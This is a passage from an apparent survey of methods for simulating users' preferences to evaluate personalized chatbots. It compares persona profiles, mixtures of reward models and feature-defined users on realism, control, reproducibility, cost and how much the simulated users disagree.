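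GPT-4o found an average of 51 attributes in each finished profile, compared with 4 in PersonaHub's. With the extra detail, the judge has to make up less, but a model made up most of that detail too. A profile that starts with a 35-year-old nurse may end up including a favourite food and an attitude to debt that aren't based on any data about real nurses.

Profiles can also come from what people have written for other purposes. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) builds 826 profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky, using up to 100 posts per person. A language model notes what each post suggests about its author, removes duplicates and contradictions, and writes a short biography. *Synthia* (2025) also draws on Bluesky and records which users interacted with each other.

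One of Li and colleagues' profiles describes a Sydney property professional who also runs an Indian catering business, follows central-bank news and likes airports. An experimenter would be unlikely to invent that combination. In a check of 50 profiles, another model found support in the users' Bluesky posts for 88.2 percent of 1,288 claims. But Bluesky's users are not typical of everyone, and people don't usually post about how they want a chatbot to answer them. People's choices between responses are more direct evidence of what they want, and *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) infers profiles from those choices.

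### Do richer profiles change the results?

Moon and colleagues compared life stories with short demographic biographies on questions from three Pew Research Center surveys. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to shift to match the human ones, so lower is better. The last column compares random halves of the human sample with each other.

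| Survey topic | Llama 3, biography | Llama 3, life story | Mixtral, biography | Mixtral, life story | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama 3, the stories reduced the distance by 3 to 11 percent. With Mixtral, they improved the results on one survey and worsened them on the other two. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18 and 27 percent, but those figures match a different experiment, which compared well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones. A random story may describe a pensioner while its attached demographics describe a student, so that experiment mainly shows the harm done by mismatched profiles.

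Wang and colleagues put six questions from the World Values Survey to 100 simulated people in each of six countries. They compared DeepPersona with OpenCharacter, an earlier collection whose profiles have about 38 identifiable attributes, and with a simpler prompt that specifies a culture but no individual. One of their measures is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Across the six countries, this gap averaged 0.57 for the cultural prompt, 0.37 for OpenCharacter and 0.32 for DeepPersona. Most of the improvement came from using individual profiles, and DeepPersona's more detailed profiles added a little.

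In another test, models used the profiles to write personal advice. Quality peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300. One of the ten scoring criteria is how many profile attributes the advice uses, which somewhat favours long profiles and makes the decline at 300 more striking. Castricato and colleagues similarly found that models tailored their answers best when they first summarized the parts of the profile relevant to the question. Age and lifestyle were among the details the models dropped most often.

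These tests use population averages or a judge's opinion of tailored advice. A profile is supposed to help simulate a particular person, and the gains on that task look much smaller. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied how much each person's survey answers differ from the average answer to the same question. With an empty profile, a language model explained 0.10 percent of the variation in these differences. Demographics raised that to 2.19 percent, and a full record of earlier surveys, including personality measures and cognitive tests, raised it to 4.44 percent.

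The records contained more information than the model used. A standard regression explained 9.00 percent of the variation with the same records, although it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question. In a second dataset, the model's predictions of people's question-specific views accounted for 13.4 percent of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 other questions. Facts about a person seem to help mainly when they are related to the question, which suggests that a census record would be a poor predictor of something like a taste for bullet points.

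*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that profiles help more on survey questions where people's answers vary widely, while models without profiles do better on questions where people mostly agree. Profiles may therefore show little benefit when tested on uncontroversial prompts, so it makes sense that PERSONA filters for controversial questions.

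Evidence on choices between chatbot responses is scarcer. Li and colleagues had a language model predict preferences from their Bluesky profiles and from invented ones. They then trained five smaller models on each set of predictions and tested the models on real choices by PRISM's participants. Training on the Bluesky predictions gave slightly better results for one model and slightly worse results for the other four. Switching between the two kinds of profile had changed only 12.8 percent of the predictions.

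Li and colleagues blame the format, because they had to reduce their biographies to PRISM's categories, such as age and birthplace, which removed most of the detail. That probably explains part of the result, but the labels would also agree if the model mostly picked the response it rated better for anyone. Rerunning the test with the full biographies would help separate the two explanations.

The benefit is clearer in their test of film recommendations. They trained the model Gemma 3 4B on predictions from several kinds of profile and tested it on Netflix data using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed likes and wrongly predicted ones. The model scored 0.408 with simple invented profiles, 0.434 with DeepPersona, 0.452 with Nemotron-Personas (a synthetic collection aligned to real-world distributions) and 0.456 with the Bluesky profiles. At least for films, a closer connection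 to real people helped more than DeepPersona's hundreds of attributes. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, found no systematic improvement from more detailed profiles.

### Whom do the profiles represent?

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used profiles with language models, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and early 2025. Only 22 (35 percent) explicitly discussed in their main text whether their profiles were representative. Some had little reason to, since 11 percent of the studies dealt with simulations or fictional people such as film characters. But 43 percent were about an undifferentiated "general population", where it matters most who is included.

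About half of the studies mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. Among the rest, gender, age and race or ethnicity were the most common, while five studies mentioned disability and only one mentioned veteran status. A third of the studies reused an existing collection of profiles unchanged, so any gaps in a popular collection spread to later work. In 60 percent of the studies, the setting was unlike ordinary use, since real users rarely begin a chat by listing their age, race and politics.

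PERSONA (Castricato et al.) is among the 63 studies and does better than most on this point. It compares its profiles with US census statistics, reports a close match, and acknowledges that the profiles cover only one country. But the match is only demographic. The census doesn't measure how many Americans want short answers, and PERSONA's instructions to GPT-4 effectively make every simulated user want them.

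## How much control does each method give the experimenter?

An experimenter may want to set how much simulated users disagree, set what one user wants, change one preference without changing the others, or get the same answer when rerunning the experiment. A method can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Setting how much a population disagrees

In a mixture population, the concentration parameter α sets how much users disagree, within the range that the ten reward models allow. A researcher can draw 1,000 weight vectors, look up the stored scores and count how often the users choose different responses. If the users agree too much, the researcher can draw a new population with a lower α in seconds.

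Profiles have no equivalent setting. An experimenter can pick a more varied set of people, but has to run the judge to find out whether their choices also vary more. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that more detailed profiles do not necessarily lie further apart in a language model's internal representations. Distance between representations is not the same as disagreement between choices, but the result is a reason not to rely on added detail to make choices more varied.

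The experimenter can also write disagreement into the profiles, for example by giving half of the users a preference for short answers and the other half a preference for long ones. This should divide the population over length, but it doesn't control what else the users might disagree about.

### Setting what one user wants

An experimenter knows the exact weights that define a user in a mixture of reward models, but those weights don't correspond to named preferences. For example, the experimenter can't tell from a weight of 0.82 on RM-Mistral-7B whether the user likes brevity, warmth or political caution.

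Zollo and colleagues tried to infer what their simulated users like from the users' choices. They simulated 1,000 users at α = 0.05 and took each user's favourite and least favourite response to every test prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression for each user, which uses a response's measurable features to estimate the probability that it is a favourite. One set of regressions used semantic features, with trained classifiers scoring each response for formality, educational value, and emotions such as caring, joy and optimism. The other used syntactic features, including the number of words, average word length, punctuation, list items, and adjectives and adverbs.

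Each regression gives a coefficient for every feature, positive if the feature is associated with favourite responses and negative if it is associated with rejected ones. The spread of a feature's coefficients across users shows how much their tastes differ. To some extent, users shared a preference for educational value and against formality.

The regressions are a useful check but a weak description of any one user. Zollo and colleagues report the coefficients but not how accurately the features predict choices, so the features might explain most of a user's taste or very little of it. Some features are also correlated. Longer responses have more unique words and more punctuation, so a regression can split a single preference for length across all three features. And since 91 percent of users at this α have most of their weight on one reward model, the 1,000 regressions probably describe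 the preferences of the same ten reward models many times over.

Choosing weights that produce a desired taste is harder. Suppose nine of the ten reward models raise a response's score as it gets longer, and the tenth lowers it by 0.1 for every extra 100 words. A mixture's average change in score per 100 words is the weighted average of the ten models' changes, so no simulated user can penalize length by more than 0.1 per 100 words. To create a user who clearly likes brevity, the experimenter has to put nearly all the weight on the tenth model, which also gives the user the other tastes built into that model.

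An experimenter using a profile can write "She likes short answers", but nobody knows in advance how much a given sentence will change the judge's choices. Castricato and colleagues tested this for PERSONA's attributes. For each attribute, they made 40 short profiles with three other attributes each, then added the tested attribute to make a second version of each profile. They rewrote 20 baseline answers to suit the profiles and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judge's choices agreed between the two versions. A low kappa meant the added attribute had a large influence. They conclude that the choices depend on the profile as a whole and that no single attribute dominates.

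This test is fairly coarse because, with 20 questions and chance agreement at 50 percent, a single changed answer lowers kappa from 1 to 0.9. Judges can also change their answers at random, and separating that noise from the attribute's influence would require the kappa between two runs of the same profile. It is also unclear from the test's description whether both versions of a person judged the same rewritten answers. If they didn't, some of the disagreement came from differences in the text. Most importantly, kappa measures how much the choices changed but not whether they changed in a sensible direction.

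An attribute may also have much more influence when it makes up a quarter of a profile than when it is one of 33. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's preference between two answers shifts when one attribute changes. A trait placed in a full DeepPersona profile kept only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone. These figures come from small base models rather than the chat models that usually serve as judges, and prompt length or the trait's position could explain the drop. Still, an experimenter who tests a sentence by itself and then adds it to a life story shouldn't expect the same effect.

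Strong wording can have the opposite problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models that a user "strongly prefers muted, understated finishes" and then asked which of two phone cases the user would choose. The models reliably followed such statements, which shifted the log odds of a choice by at least 6.2 on the researchers' internal measure, enough to turn an even choice into about 500 to 1. An effect that large would be too strong if Ana only mildly likes religious language and would give it up for better practical advice. In a mixture, the experimenter can move a weight from 0.3 to 0.4, but in a written profile there is no obvious wording for "slightly more than before".

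### Changing one preference and nothing else

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how well a chatbot adapts when Ana loses her faith. Ana's taste for religious language should change while her taste in soup recipes stays the same.

In a mixture, moving 0.1 of the weight from reward model A to reward model B changes a response's score by 0.1 × (B's score − A's score). The experimenter can therefore list every choice that will change before running the simulation. But the new weights affect every prompt on which A and B score responses differently. If the two models differ on recipes as well as religion, a shift meant to change Ana's religious preferences may also change her favourite soup. The experimenter can predict this side effect exactly but often can't avoid it, because each reward model combines many tastes in one score.

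A written profile seems to give the experimenter more control, because they can edit one line and leave the others alone. Ren and colleagues tested whether the model's other choices stay the same after such an edit. In one experiment, they changed a user from risk-seeking to cautious and asked the model to choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. If the probabilities shifted by more than 0.15, they counted it as a failure to keep the choice stable. For example, if the risk-seeking user picks tangerine 70 percent of the time and the cautious one 50 percent, the shift is 0.20 and the test fails.

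If the profile didn't mention colour, the choice of phone case often shifted with the user's attitude to risk. This may not be a mistake, since people who take risks might prefer bright colours, and a judge has to fill the gaps in a profile. The researchers therefore tried adding either a clear colour preference or a statement that the user had no consistent leaning either way.

The comparison used five open models and 477 constructed situations in which the edited trait should not have affected the other choice. When the profile gave a clear preference, the choice probabilities shifted by more than 0.15 in at most 3.6 percent of situations. When the profile said the user had no preference, they shifted that much in 38 to 76 percent of situations, depending on the model. A neutral user's probabilities should not depend on their attitude to risk, even if the user doesn't choose each option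 half the time.

Ren and colleagues found that the models' choices often shifted even when the models could correctly report the profile's neutral statement about colour. Adding a detailed life story to the prompt didn't solve the problem, since choices still shifted in 41 to 71 percent of situations.

An experimenter can therefore protect Ana's taste for short answers by writing that she strongly prefers them, but writing that she has no preference doesn't work reliably. Stating a strong preference gives her one that she wasn't supposed to have, and it can also weaken the trait under study. In one of the five models, adding a colour preference cut the effect of the risk trait on risky decisions by 18 percent.

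These side effects can distort an experiment's main result. In another test, models chose between two investment funds for users with no colour preference, and the researchers attached random colour labels to the funds' brochures. When the riskier fund had the vivid label, it was chosen for risk-seeking users 95 percentage points more often than for cautious ones. With the labels swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Swapping the labels had a large effect of this sort in three of the five models and almost none in the other two. Ren and colleagues also found large differences between traits, and two models kept nearly all choices between red and blue stable. An experimenter may therefore get an edit without side effects, but has to test for them with the particular model and traits.

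*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated users who browse lists of films and music. Each user has an "activity" trait meant to control only how long they keep browsing. When the researchers changed low-activity users to high activity and left their tastes alone, the users accepted more items that didn't match those tastes.

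In one test of a simulator called Agent4Rec, only two of the 20 films on each list suited the user. Raising the activity trait increased the average number of pages viewed from 1.0 to 3.9, but also increased the average satisfaction score from 3.1 to 6.5, even though the recommendations were no better. Real people seem to behave differently, since more active users in the MovieLens film data gave lower ratings on average. The simulator had therefore linked two traits that the experimenters wanted to keep separate, and in the wrong direction.

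Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by moving part of the decision out of the language model. Their program compares each page with the user's past choices, labels it as above, at or below the user's normal standard, and makes the user leave after two poor pages in a row. This gives the experimenter more control, mainly because a fixed rule replaces some of the model's judgement.

Irrelevant details in a persona can also affect a model's output. *Principled Personas* (2025) tests how well language models perform tasks when given a persona, and finds that details such as a name or a colour often made performance worse, even for the largest models. The quirks and mannerisms in PERSONA's profiles could plausibly have similar unintended effects, although the tasks tested were not preference judgements.

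A user simulated from a written profile can also change when the experimenter hasn't edited the profile. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a 30-year-old man who tries two health-coaching chatbots. One discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the language model may simulate a serious athlete with the first chatbot and a less active man with the second. If the second chatbot gets a higher satisfaction score, the reason may be that it coaches better or that its simulated user was easier to please.

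Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the simulated user about something the chatbot couldn't have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between the two chatbots, the experiment has compared different people. They found such differences in several major families of models. Adding relevant facts to the profile reduced the drift. Less relevant facts helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. For the coaching experiment, the man's exercise habits would be an obvious addition.

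A mixture doesn't have this problem, because nothing a chatbot writes can change a user's weights. The problem may also be smaller for judges that compare two responses in a single prompt than for judges that hold whole conversations, since the same imagined person reads both responses. But the model could still imagine a different person from one preference pair to the next.

### Getting the same answer again, and what it costs

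Zollo and colleagues checked that their reward models' scores were reproducible. Anyone with the stored scores and a user's weights can recover that user's choices among the original responses without running a model. To score new responses, a researcher can download the same ten reward models, which don't change unless someone replaces the files.

A profile-prompted user consists of the profile and the model that reads it, so an experimenter needs both to reproduce the user. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to create their preference pairs and to judge new responses, partly so that later researchers could test against the same preferences. That works only while OpenAI keeps offering the same version of GPT-4. A downloaded open model is safer, though Zhou and colleagues found that even the numerical precision of the calculations changed some of their results for full profiles.

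Switching to a newer model can change the simulated users unevenly. Zhou and colleagues examined how further training altered the effects of 57 attributes on three kinds of question. In OLMo-3, one stage of training strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types. An experimenter who corrected for the upgrade by scaling every effect equally would get the effect of gender wrong.

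Reusing measured attribute effects is riskier with an unrelated model than with a later version of the same model. When Zhou and colleagues used the effects in one model to predict those in an unrelated one, the predictions typically removed 47 percent of the squared error that would come from assuming no effects. Scaling the effects from an earlier version of the same model removed 62 to 79 percent. In all six models tested, rewording the prompt also changed the effects enough that measuring them again gave better predictions than reusing the old measurements. At 64 questions per attribute, new measurements required about 36,700 prompts for each pair of model versions.

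A judge may give different answers to the same prompt, even when the model is the same. Experimenters can lower the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, but a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output from every service. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tests for this variation by repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, on both a hosted model and one running locally. Experimenters could use the same simple procedure to measure how often a simulated user contradicts itself.

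The order of the responses is another source of variation, because language-model judges often favour a response because of its position. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* counts a preference only if the same response wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Ren and colleagues measured shifts separately for each order before averaging them, so that opposite shifts couldn't cancel out. A reward model scores each response separately, so their order can't affect the scores.

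Suppose 1,000 users each judge the same 1,000 preference pairs. With written profiles, this takes a million judgements, or two million if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With a mixture, ten reward models score each of the 2,000 responses once, which takes 20,000 scorings. The experimenter then multiplies these scores by each user's weights. For 10,000 users, the profile method needs 20 million judgements to cover both orders, while the mixture still needs 20,000 scorings.

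An experimenter can avoid the order problem by having a reward model read the profile and score each response separately, as Zollo and colleagues did in their test of profiles. But every profile still needs its own scores. With 500 profiles and eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, this method requires four million scores, while a mixture population of any size requires 80,000.

### Users defined by known features

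*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) sorts existing user models into flat descriptions that offer nothing to measure, learned representations that nobody can interpret, and scripted behaviours that don't generalize. The first criticism applies to written profiles. The second largely applies to mixtures of reward models, since the experimenter knows the weights but can't easily interpret them. Barreto and colleagues avoid both problems by defining users with 13 features that a program can compute from the text.

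Some of the features are simple, such as a response's length, its average sentence length, and its shares of vowels and punctuation. Others are the proportions of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns. The most complex features concern meaning, such as the proportion of words in the response that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues scale each feature from 0 to 1 and then centre it, so that values above the median are positive and those below it are negative.

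Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 2^13, or 8,192, possible users. A user's score for response y to prompt x is

score(x, y) = Σ s_i · f_i(x, y)

where f_i is the value of the i-th feature and s_i is +1 if the user likes it and −1 if not. The user prefers the response with the higher score.

One parameter, p, sets how alike the users are. It is the probability that a user likes any given feature. The program draws each like or dislike independently, so two users differ on a given feature with probability 2p(1 − p).

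| p | Chance that two users differ on a feature | Average number of differences out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 5.5 |
| 0.875 | 22% | 2.8 |
| 0.9375 | 12% | 1.5 |

The design gives almost complete control. Every taste has a name, the computation gives the same answer every time, and scoring a new response doesn't require a language model. An experimenter can also change one taste by itself. For example, reversing a user's taste for length changes the gap between two responses' scores by twice their difference in length, on the feature's scale. If the responses are equally long, the choice can't change, which neither a mixture nor a profile can guarantee.

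Barreto and colleagues used this control to test what happens when the people who supply training data differ from the people a chatbot serves. They kept p at 0.65 for the new users and varied it for those who supplied the training data. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of both their personalized reward model and a standard one, but it reduced the standard one's much more. This experiment would be difficult with profiles, because nobody could set the size of the mismatch in advance.

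The drawback is that the users have very odd tastes. Few people judge a response by its share of vowels, and no setting of the 13 features could make Ana prefer a reply because it mentions faith. Every taste also has the same nominal strength, and users can't be indifferent to a feature, though an experimenter could fix that by allowing weights such as 0 or 0.5. The features also aren't independent in real text. A response with a higher proportion of nouns has less room for verbs and adjectives, so a user who likes all three has to trade them off.

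The users' odd tastes may also affect which methods look good. Barreto and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's past choices and asked them to predict another. Both performed at about the level of chance, while the researchers' own method, which learns its features from many users' choices, was right about 70 percent of the time. When they instead defined a user by GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, the two models were right 62 to 64 percent of the time, and Gemini did about as well without seeing any past choices. They suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on what they had already learned about good responses. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at spotting unusual patterns. But a method that relies on a general sense of what people like will always be at a disadvantage on a benchmark whose users care about vowels and alliteration.

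As a compromise, an experimenter could ask a language model such as GPT-4 to rate how religious each reply is, store the ratings, and give Ana a positive weight on them. The experimenter could then name her taste and adjust its strength, and the number of ratings needed would depend on the number of replies rather than the number of users. Barreto and colleagues considered using the GPT-4 ratings that came with their dataset, but decided against it because they needed features they could compute quickly and unambiguously for new replies. Each new reply would need another call to the language model, and a different version of that model may rate the same reply differently.

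## Which method produces more disagreement between users?

In a direct comparison by Zollo and colleagues, users simulated with mixtures of reward models disagreed much more than users simulated with written profiles. The comparison was a poor test of profiles, though, because the researchers used very short ones and gave them to a reward model whose scores may have depended little on them. Profiles that state what kind of response a person likes can produce far more disagreement than mixtures do, at least when the responses differ in the same ways as the users' preferences.

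### The comparison in PersonalLLM

Zollo and colleagues used mixtures of ten reward models to simulate 1,000 users at each of three values of the concentration parameter α (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). Each user voted for a favourite among the eight stored responses to each of 1,000 test prompts. For the profile method, they drew 500 descriptions at random from PersonaHub and had one of the ten reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, score the responses for each description.

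| Measure | Mixtures | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response won a majority of the votes | about 50% | about 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five responses were somebody's favourite | about 60% | about 30% |
| Votes across the eight models that wrote the responses | fairly evenly spread | concentrated on four |

These are rounded figures for the mixtures as a whole. Within the mixtures, users agreed more as α rose.

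Zollo and colleagues conclude that profiles produce preferences "only half as diverse" as mixtures. That fits the second row of the table, which shows 30 percent for profiles and 60 percent for mixtures. But it understates the difference in the first row, where mixtures left about half of the prompts without a majority winner and profiles only about a tenth.

Neither population came close to the greatest possible disagreement. At a low α, nearly every mixture matches one of the ten reward models. If each model's top-scoring response were random, at least five of the eight responses would be ranked first by some model on 94 percent of prompts, and a majority of the models would rank the same response first on fewer than 1 percent. The actual figures are about 60 and 50 percent, so the reward models often give their highest score to the same response.

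The two populations also differed in size, which affects the number of responses that get a vote. A response that one user in 500 likes best has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one vote from 500 randomly drawn users, and an 86 percent chance with 1,000. With another 500 profiles, the 30 percent in the table would probably have been somewhat higher. But population size has little effect on whether one response wins a majority, so it can't explain the gap between 50 and 90 percent.

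A more serious problem is that the mixtures drew on ten reward models and the profiles on only one, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. If the profiles had had no effect on its scores, all 500 users would have made identical choices. Votes were concentrated on four responding models, which suggests that the reward model's own biases affected the choices whichever profile it received. A fairer test would divide the profiles among all ten reward models, or give them to a chat model with an instruction to choose as the person described would.

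The profiles were also unhelpful. When a prompt asks for words that rhyme with "cat", even a perfect judge might have little reason to choose differently for a nurse than for an accountant.

### Do reward models use a profile?

Reward models normally learn without a description of the reader, so they might treat a profile as part of the request or as irrelevant text.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognize the answer that suits a profile. Each of its 8,298 test cases has a profile, a question and two answers, and human evaluators chose the answer that was more helpful and fitted the person better. In the easy cases, the worse answer is usually generic or a poor match for the person. The differences are subtler in the medium and hard cases, and the hard cases are the ones the evaluators agreed on less.

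One of the reward models tested, RM-Mistral-7B, is among PersonalLLM's ten. On questions written for a specific profile, it picked the right answer in 84 percent of easy cases, 73 percent of medium ones and 68 percent of hard ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4.1, a leading chat model at the time, scored 91, 77 and 69 percent. At first sight, the reward model seems to use profiles nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

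But a reward model could do well here without using the profile. Tailored answers are often more detailed than generic ones, and the evaluators also rewarded helpfulness. Tao and colleagues had another reward model rate every answer on five general qualities. Picking the answer with the higher verbosity rating was right in 84 percent of the easy cases, the same as RM-Mistral-7B. In the hard cases, the best of the five ratings was right 65 percent of the time, only about three points below RM-Mistral-7B. It isn't clear whether the model that produced the ratings could see the profiles, so its ratings may partly depend on them.

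Removing the profile and seeing whether accuracy falls is a simple way to check whether a model uses it. Tao and colleagues did this for chat and reasoning models, which consistently did better with a profile, so chat models do use profiles. They don't report the same comparison for reward models, so their results don't show how much RM-Mistral-7B uses profiles. They didn't test FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

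Reward models can improve at this task with training. Tao and colleagues made 10,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote both answers in each pair, using a profile for the preferred answer but not for the rejected one. Adding these pairs to the training data of a small Qwen model raised its accuracy from 34 to 86 percent on the easy specific cases, but only from 55 to 57 percent on the hard ones. The model may have learned to prefer anything that sounds personal. The training pairs could not correct this, because none of them included both an answer written for the right person and one written for somebody else. PERSONA's preference pairs also lack this comparison.

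*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives more direct evidence that descriptions of people do not reliably steer reward models. It adds descriptions of 180 demographic groups to prompts and compares the opinions that reward models favour with those of the group described. Most of the models matched the groups better without the descriptions. Two reward models built on Pythia, the language model behind two of PersonalLLM's ten reward models, barely changed how often they rewarded stereotyped text.

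Other reward models' scores do change depending on who is asking, but this doesn't always change which response scores highest. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score the same response twice, changing only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The response got systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. A uniform bonus like this cannot make simulated users disagree about which response is best, because adding two points to all eight scores doesn't change which one is highest.

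The model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt, and this could change the top-ranked response. But PersonalLLM's eight responses came from models that saw no profile, so they contained little tailored content to reward.

Zollo and colleagues measured how much one short user description changes one reward model's ranking of answers that weren't tailored to the user. Their result is a good reason not to simulate users that way, but it doesn't show how much simulated users disagree when a chat model judges answers from written profiles.

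### Do chat models produce more varied judges?

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) provides some evidence that written profiles can produce disagreement between users. It compares preferences simulated with a mix of personas to the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a single model rated the responses. The average score from a panel of automated judges had a correlation of 0.89 with the UltraFeedback labels, but only 0.62 with the persona-based preferences. If the personas' preferences differ, a general sense of quality should predict them less well, as it did here. However, random choices would also lower the correlation, so the result is an upper limit on how much disagreement the personas added.

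*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) helps separate the two. It gives language-model judges written personas and shows them each pair of outputs in both orders. In one comparison of summaries, the preferred response changed with the order in 14 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the persona. Results that held in both orders were much more stable. Reversals in preference persisted with judges from other model families, and five out of six persisted when the researchers reworded the personas.

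Order effects can make users with identical tastes seem to disagree. Suppose two such judges see the same 100 preference pairs, and both pick whichever response comes first on the same 20. If each judge sees the responses in a separate random order, they will choose differently on about 10 of those 20 pairs. An experimenter who doesn't check both orders would report about 10 percent disagreement, all of it caused by the order of the responses.

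A judge can also work from a record of a person's past choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) shows a model up to eight judgements by one human evaluator and asks it to predict that evaluator's other judgements. With eight examples, the model matched 52.5 percent of the evaluator's helpfulness labels. With examples from other evaluators, it matched 48.3 percent. This drop of about four points is small, so the model captured only a little of how the evaluators differed.

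### Counting dissenters in three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in PersonalLLM, in the Reddit TL;DR data and in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users have written preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Each dimension has two opposing options, such as expert and beginner. They counted the preference pairs on which at least one user dissents and those on which at least 30 percent do. They also compared each user's choices with the majority's.

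| Dataset | Users | At least one dissents | At least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 sets of written preferences | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Disagreement is more common in PersonalLLM than in TL;DR, but fewer of PersonalLLM's pairs reach the threshold of 30 percent dissent. On 71 percent of PersonalLLM's pairs, one or two of the eight reward models disagree with the rest. Two of eight is only 25 percent, so a pair needs three dissenters to reach the threshold. In TL;DR's groups of five, two dissenters are already 40 percent, and when there is disagreement, the group is often split three to two.

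In PersonalLLM, users disagree on 87 percent of pairs, largely because of one user, the eighth reward model. It agrees with the majority on only 33 percent of pairs and dissents on the other 67 percent. On just 20 percent of pairs, the eighth model sides with the majority while another model dissents.

Agreement well below 50 percent means this model tends to prefer what the others reject. It isn't clear which of PersonalLLM's ten reward models it is, but it may be the cost model, which would behave like this if nobody had reversed the sign of its scores. Reversing its choices would raise its agreement with the majority to about 67 percent and remove much of the dataset's disagreement. An unusual but genuine taste could also explain the low figure, so the sign needs checking before anyone treats this user as a minority whose views deserve protection.

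Adding users raises one measure and lowers the other. Suppose each user in a group disagrees with the common view on a random 10 percent of pairs.

| Users in the group | Pairs with at least one dissenter | Pairs with at least 30% dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 4% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% |

People in these three groups are equally likely to dissent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one dissenter, but less likely to have an unusually high share of them. If workers dissent independently, as assumed above, TL;DR's 49 percent would rise to about 66 percent with eight workers instead of five. That would close less than half of its gap with PersonalLLM.

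A better measure for comparing the datasets is how often two randomly chosen users disagree, because it doesn't depend systematically on the size of the group. It is possible to estimate this from the figures of Dong and colleagues. With one dissenter among five workers, 4 of the 10 possible pairings of workers disagree, and with two dissenters, 6 of the 10 do. TL;DR has one dissenter on 22 percent of its preference pairs and two on 27 percent, so the average disagreement is

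0.22 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.25

This assumes that all five workers judged every pair, which may not be true, but the result is close to the 28 percent disagreement implied by the 72 percent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported. The same calculation gives 26 to 40 percent for PersonalLLM, depending on how many of its pairs have one dissenter and how many have two. For P-SOUPS it gives 53 to 59 percent.

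PersonalLLM's reward models therefore disagree at least about as often as TL;DR's workers, and perhaps considerably more. But each of these eight "users" is a single reward model. Actual mixtures put some of their weight on the same models, so they would usually disagree less, especially at α = 0.1.

The workers are also a low benchmark for human disagreement. Their employers had trained them to apply the same criteria, so people who choose freely between chatbot replies probably disagree more. Some of the workers' disagreement may also come from inconsistency rather than taste. Dong and colleagues note that people are less consistent when they have no strong opinion or when the responses are nearly the same.

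P-SOUPS shows that written preferences can produce almost any amount of disagreement, because an experimenter can write opposing ones. The dataset's responses also increase disagreement, because a model wrote them when prompted with different preferences. A pair might contain one answer for an expert and one for a beginner. If both answers were for experts, users who want opposite levels of expertise would have less to disagree about. Dong and colleagues call the near-universal disagreement an artifact of this construction and warn that results on P-SOUPS may not generalize.

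Because the three datasets use different prompts and responses, we can't tell from the table which method produces more disagreement between users. To find out, mixtures, several kinds of profile-prompted judge and people would all have to judge the same set of responses.

### Why reward models may agree too much

Averaging over many people's choices hides much of their disagreement. In the earlier example, where 70 people in 100 choose the secular reply, two people drawn at random disagree 42 percent of the time. Two reward models, each trained on a separate sample of 1,000 of these people, would almost always both score the secular reply higher. They would disagree only if their samples came from different populations, if opinion were close to evenly split, or if one model made a mistake.

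Barreto and colleagues ran into this problem when they used reward models as users. Elsewhere in their study they simulated users with known features, but here they wanted users whose preferences came from human data. They applied PersonalLLM's ten reward models to the first two responses to each of its prompts. For UltraFeedback, they used eight public reward models, five of which are also among PersonalLLM's ten. The models tended to agree so much that there might have been little need to tell them apart, so the researchers discarded every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority.

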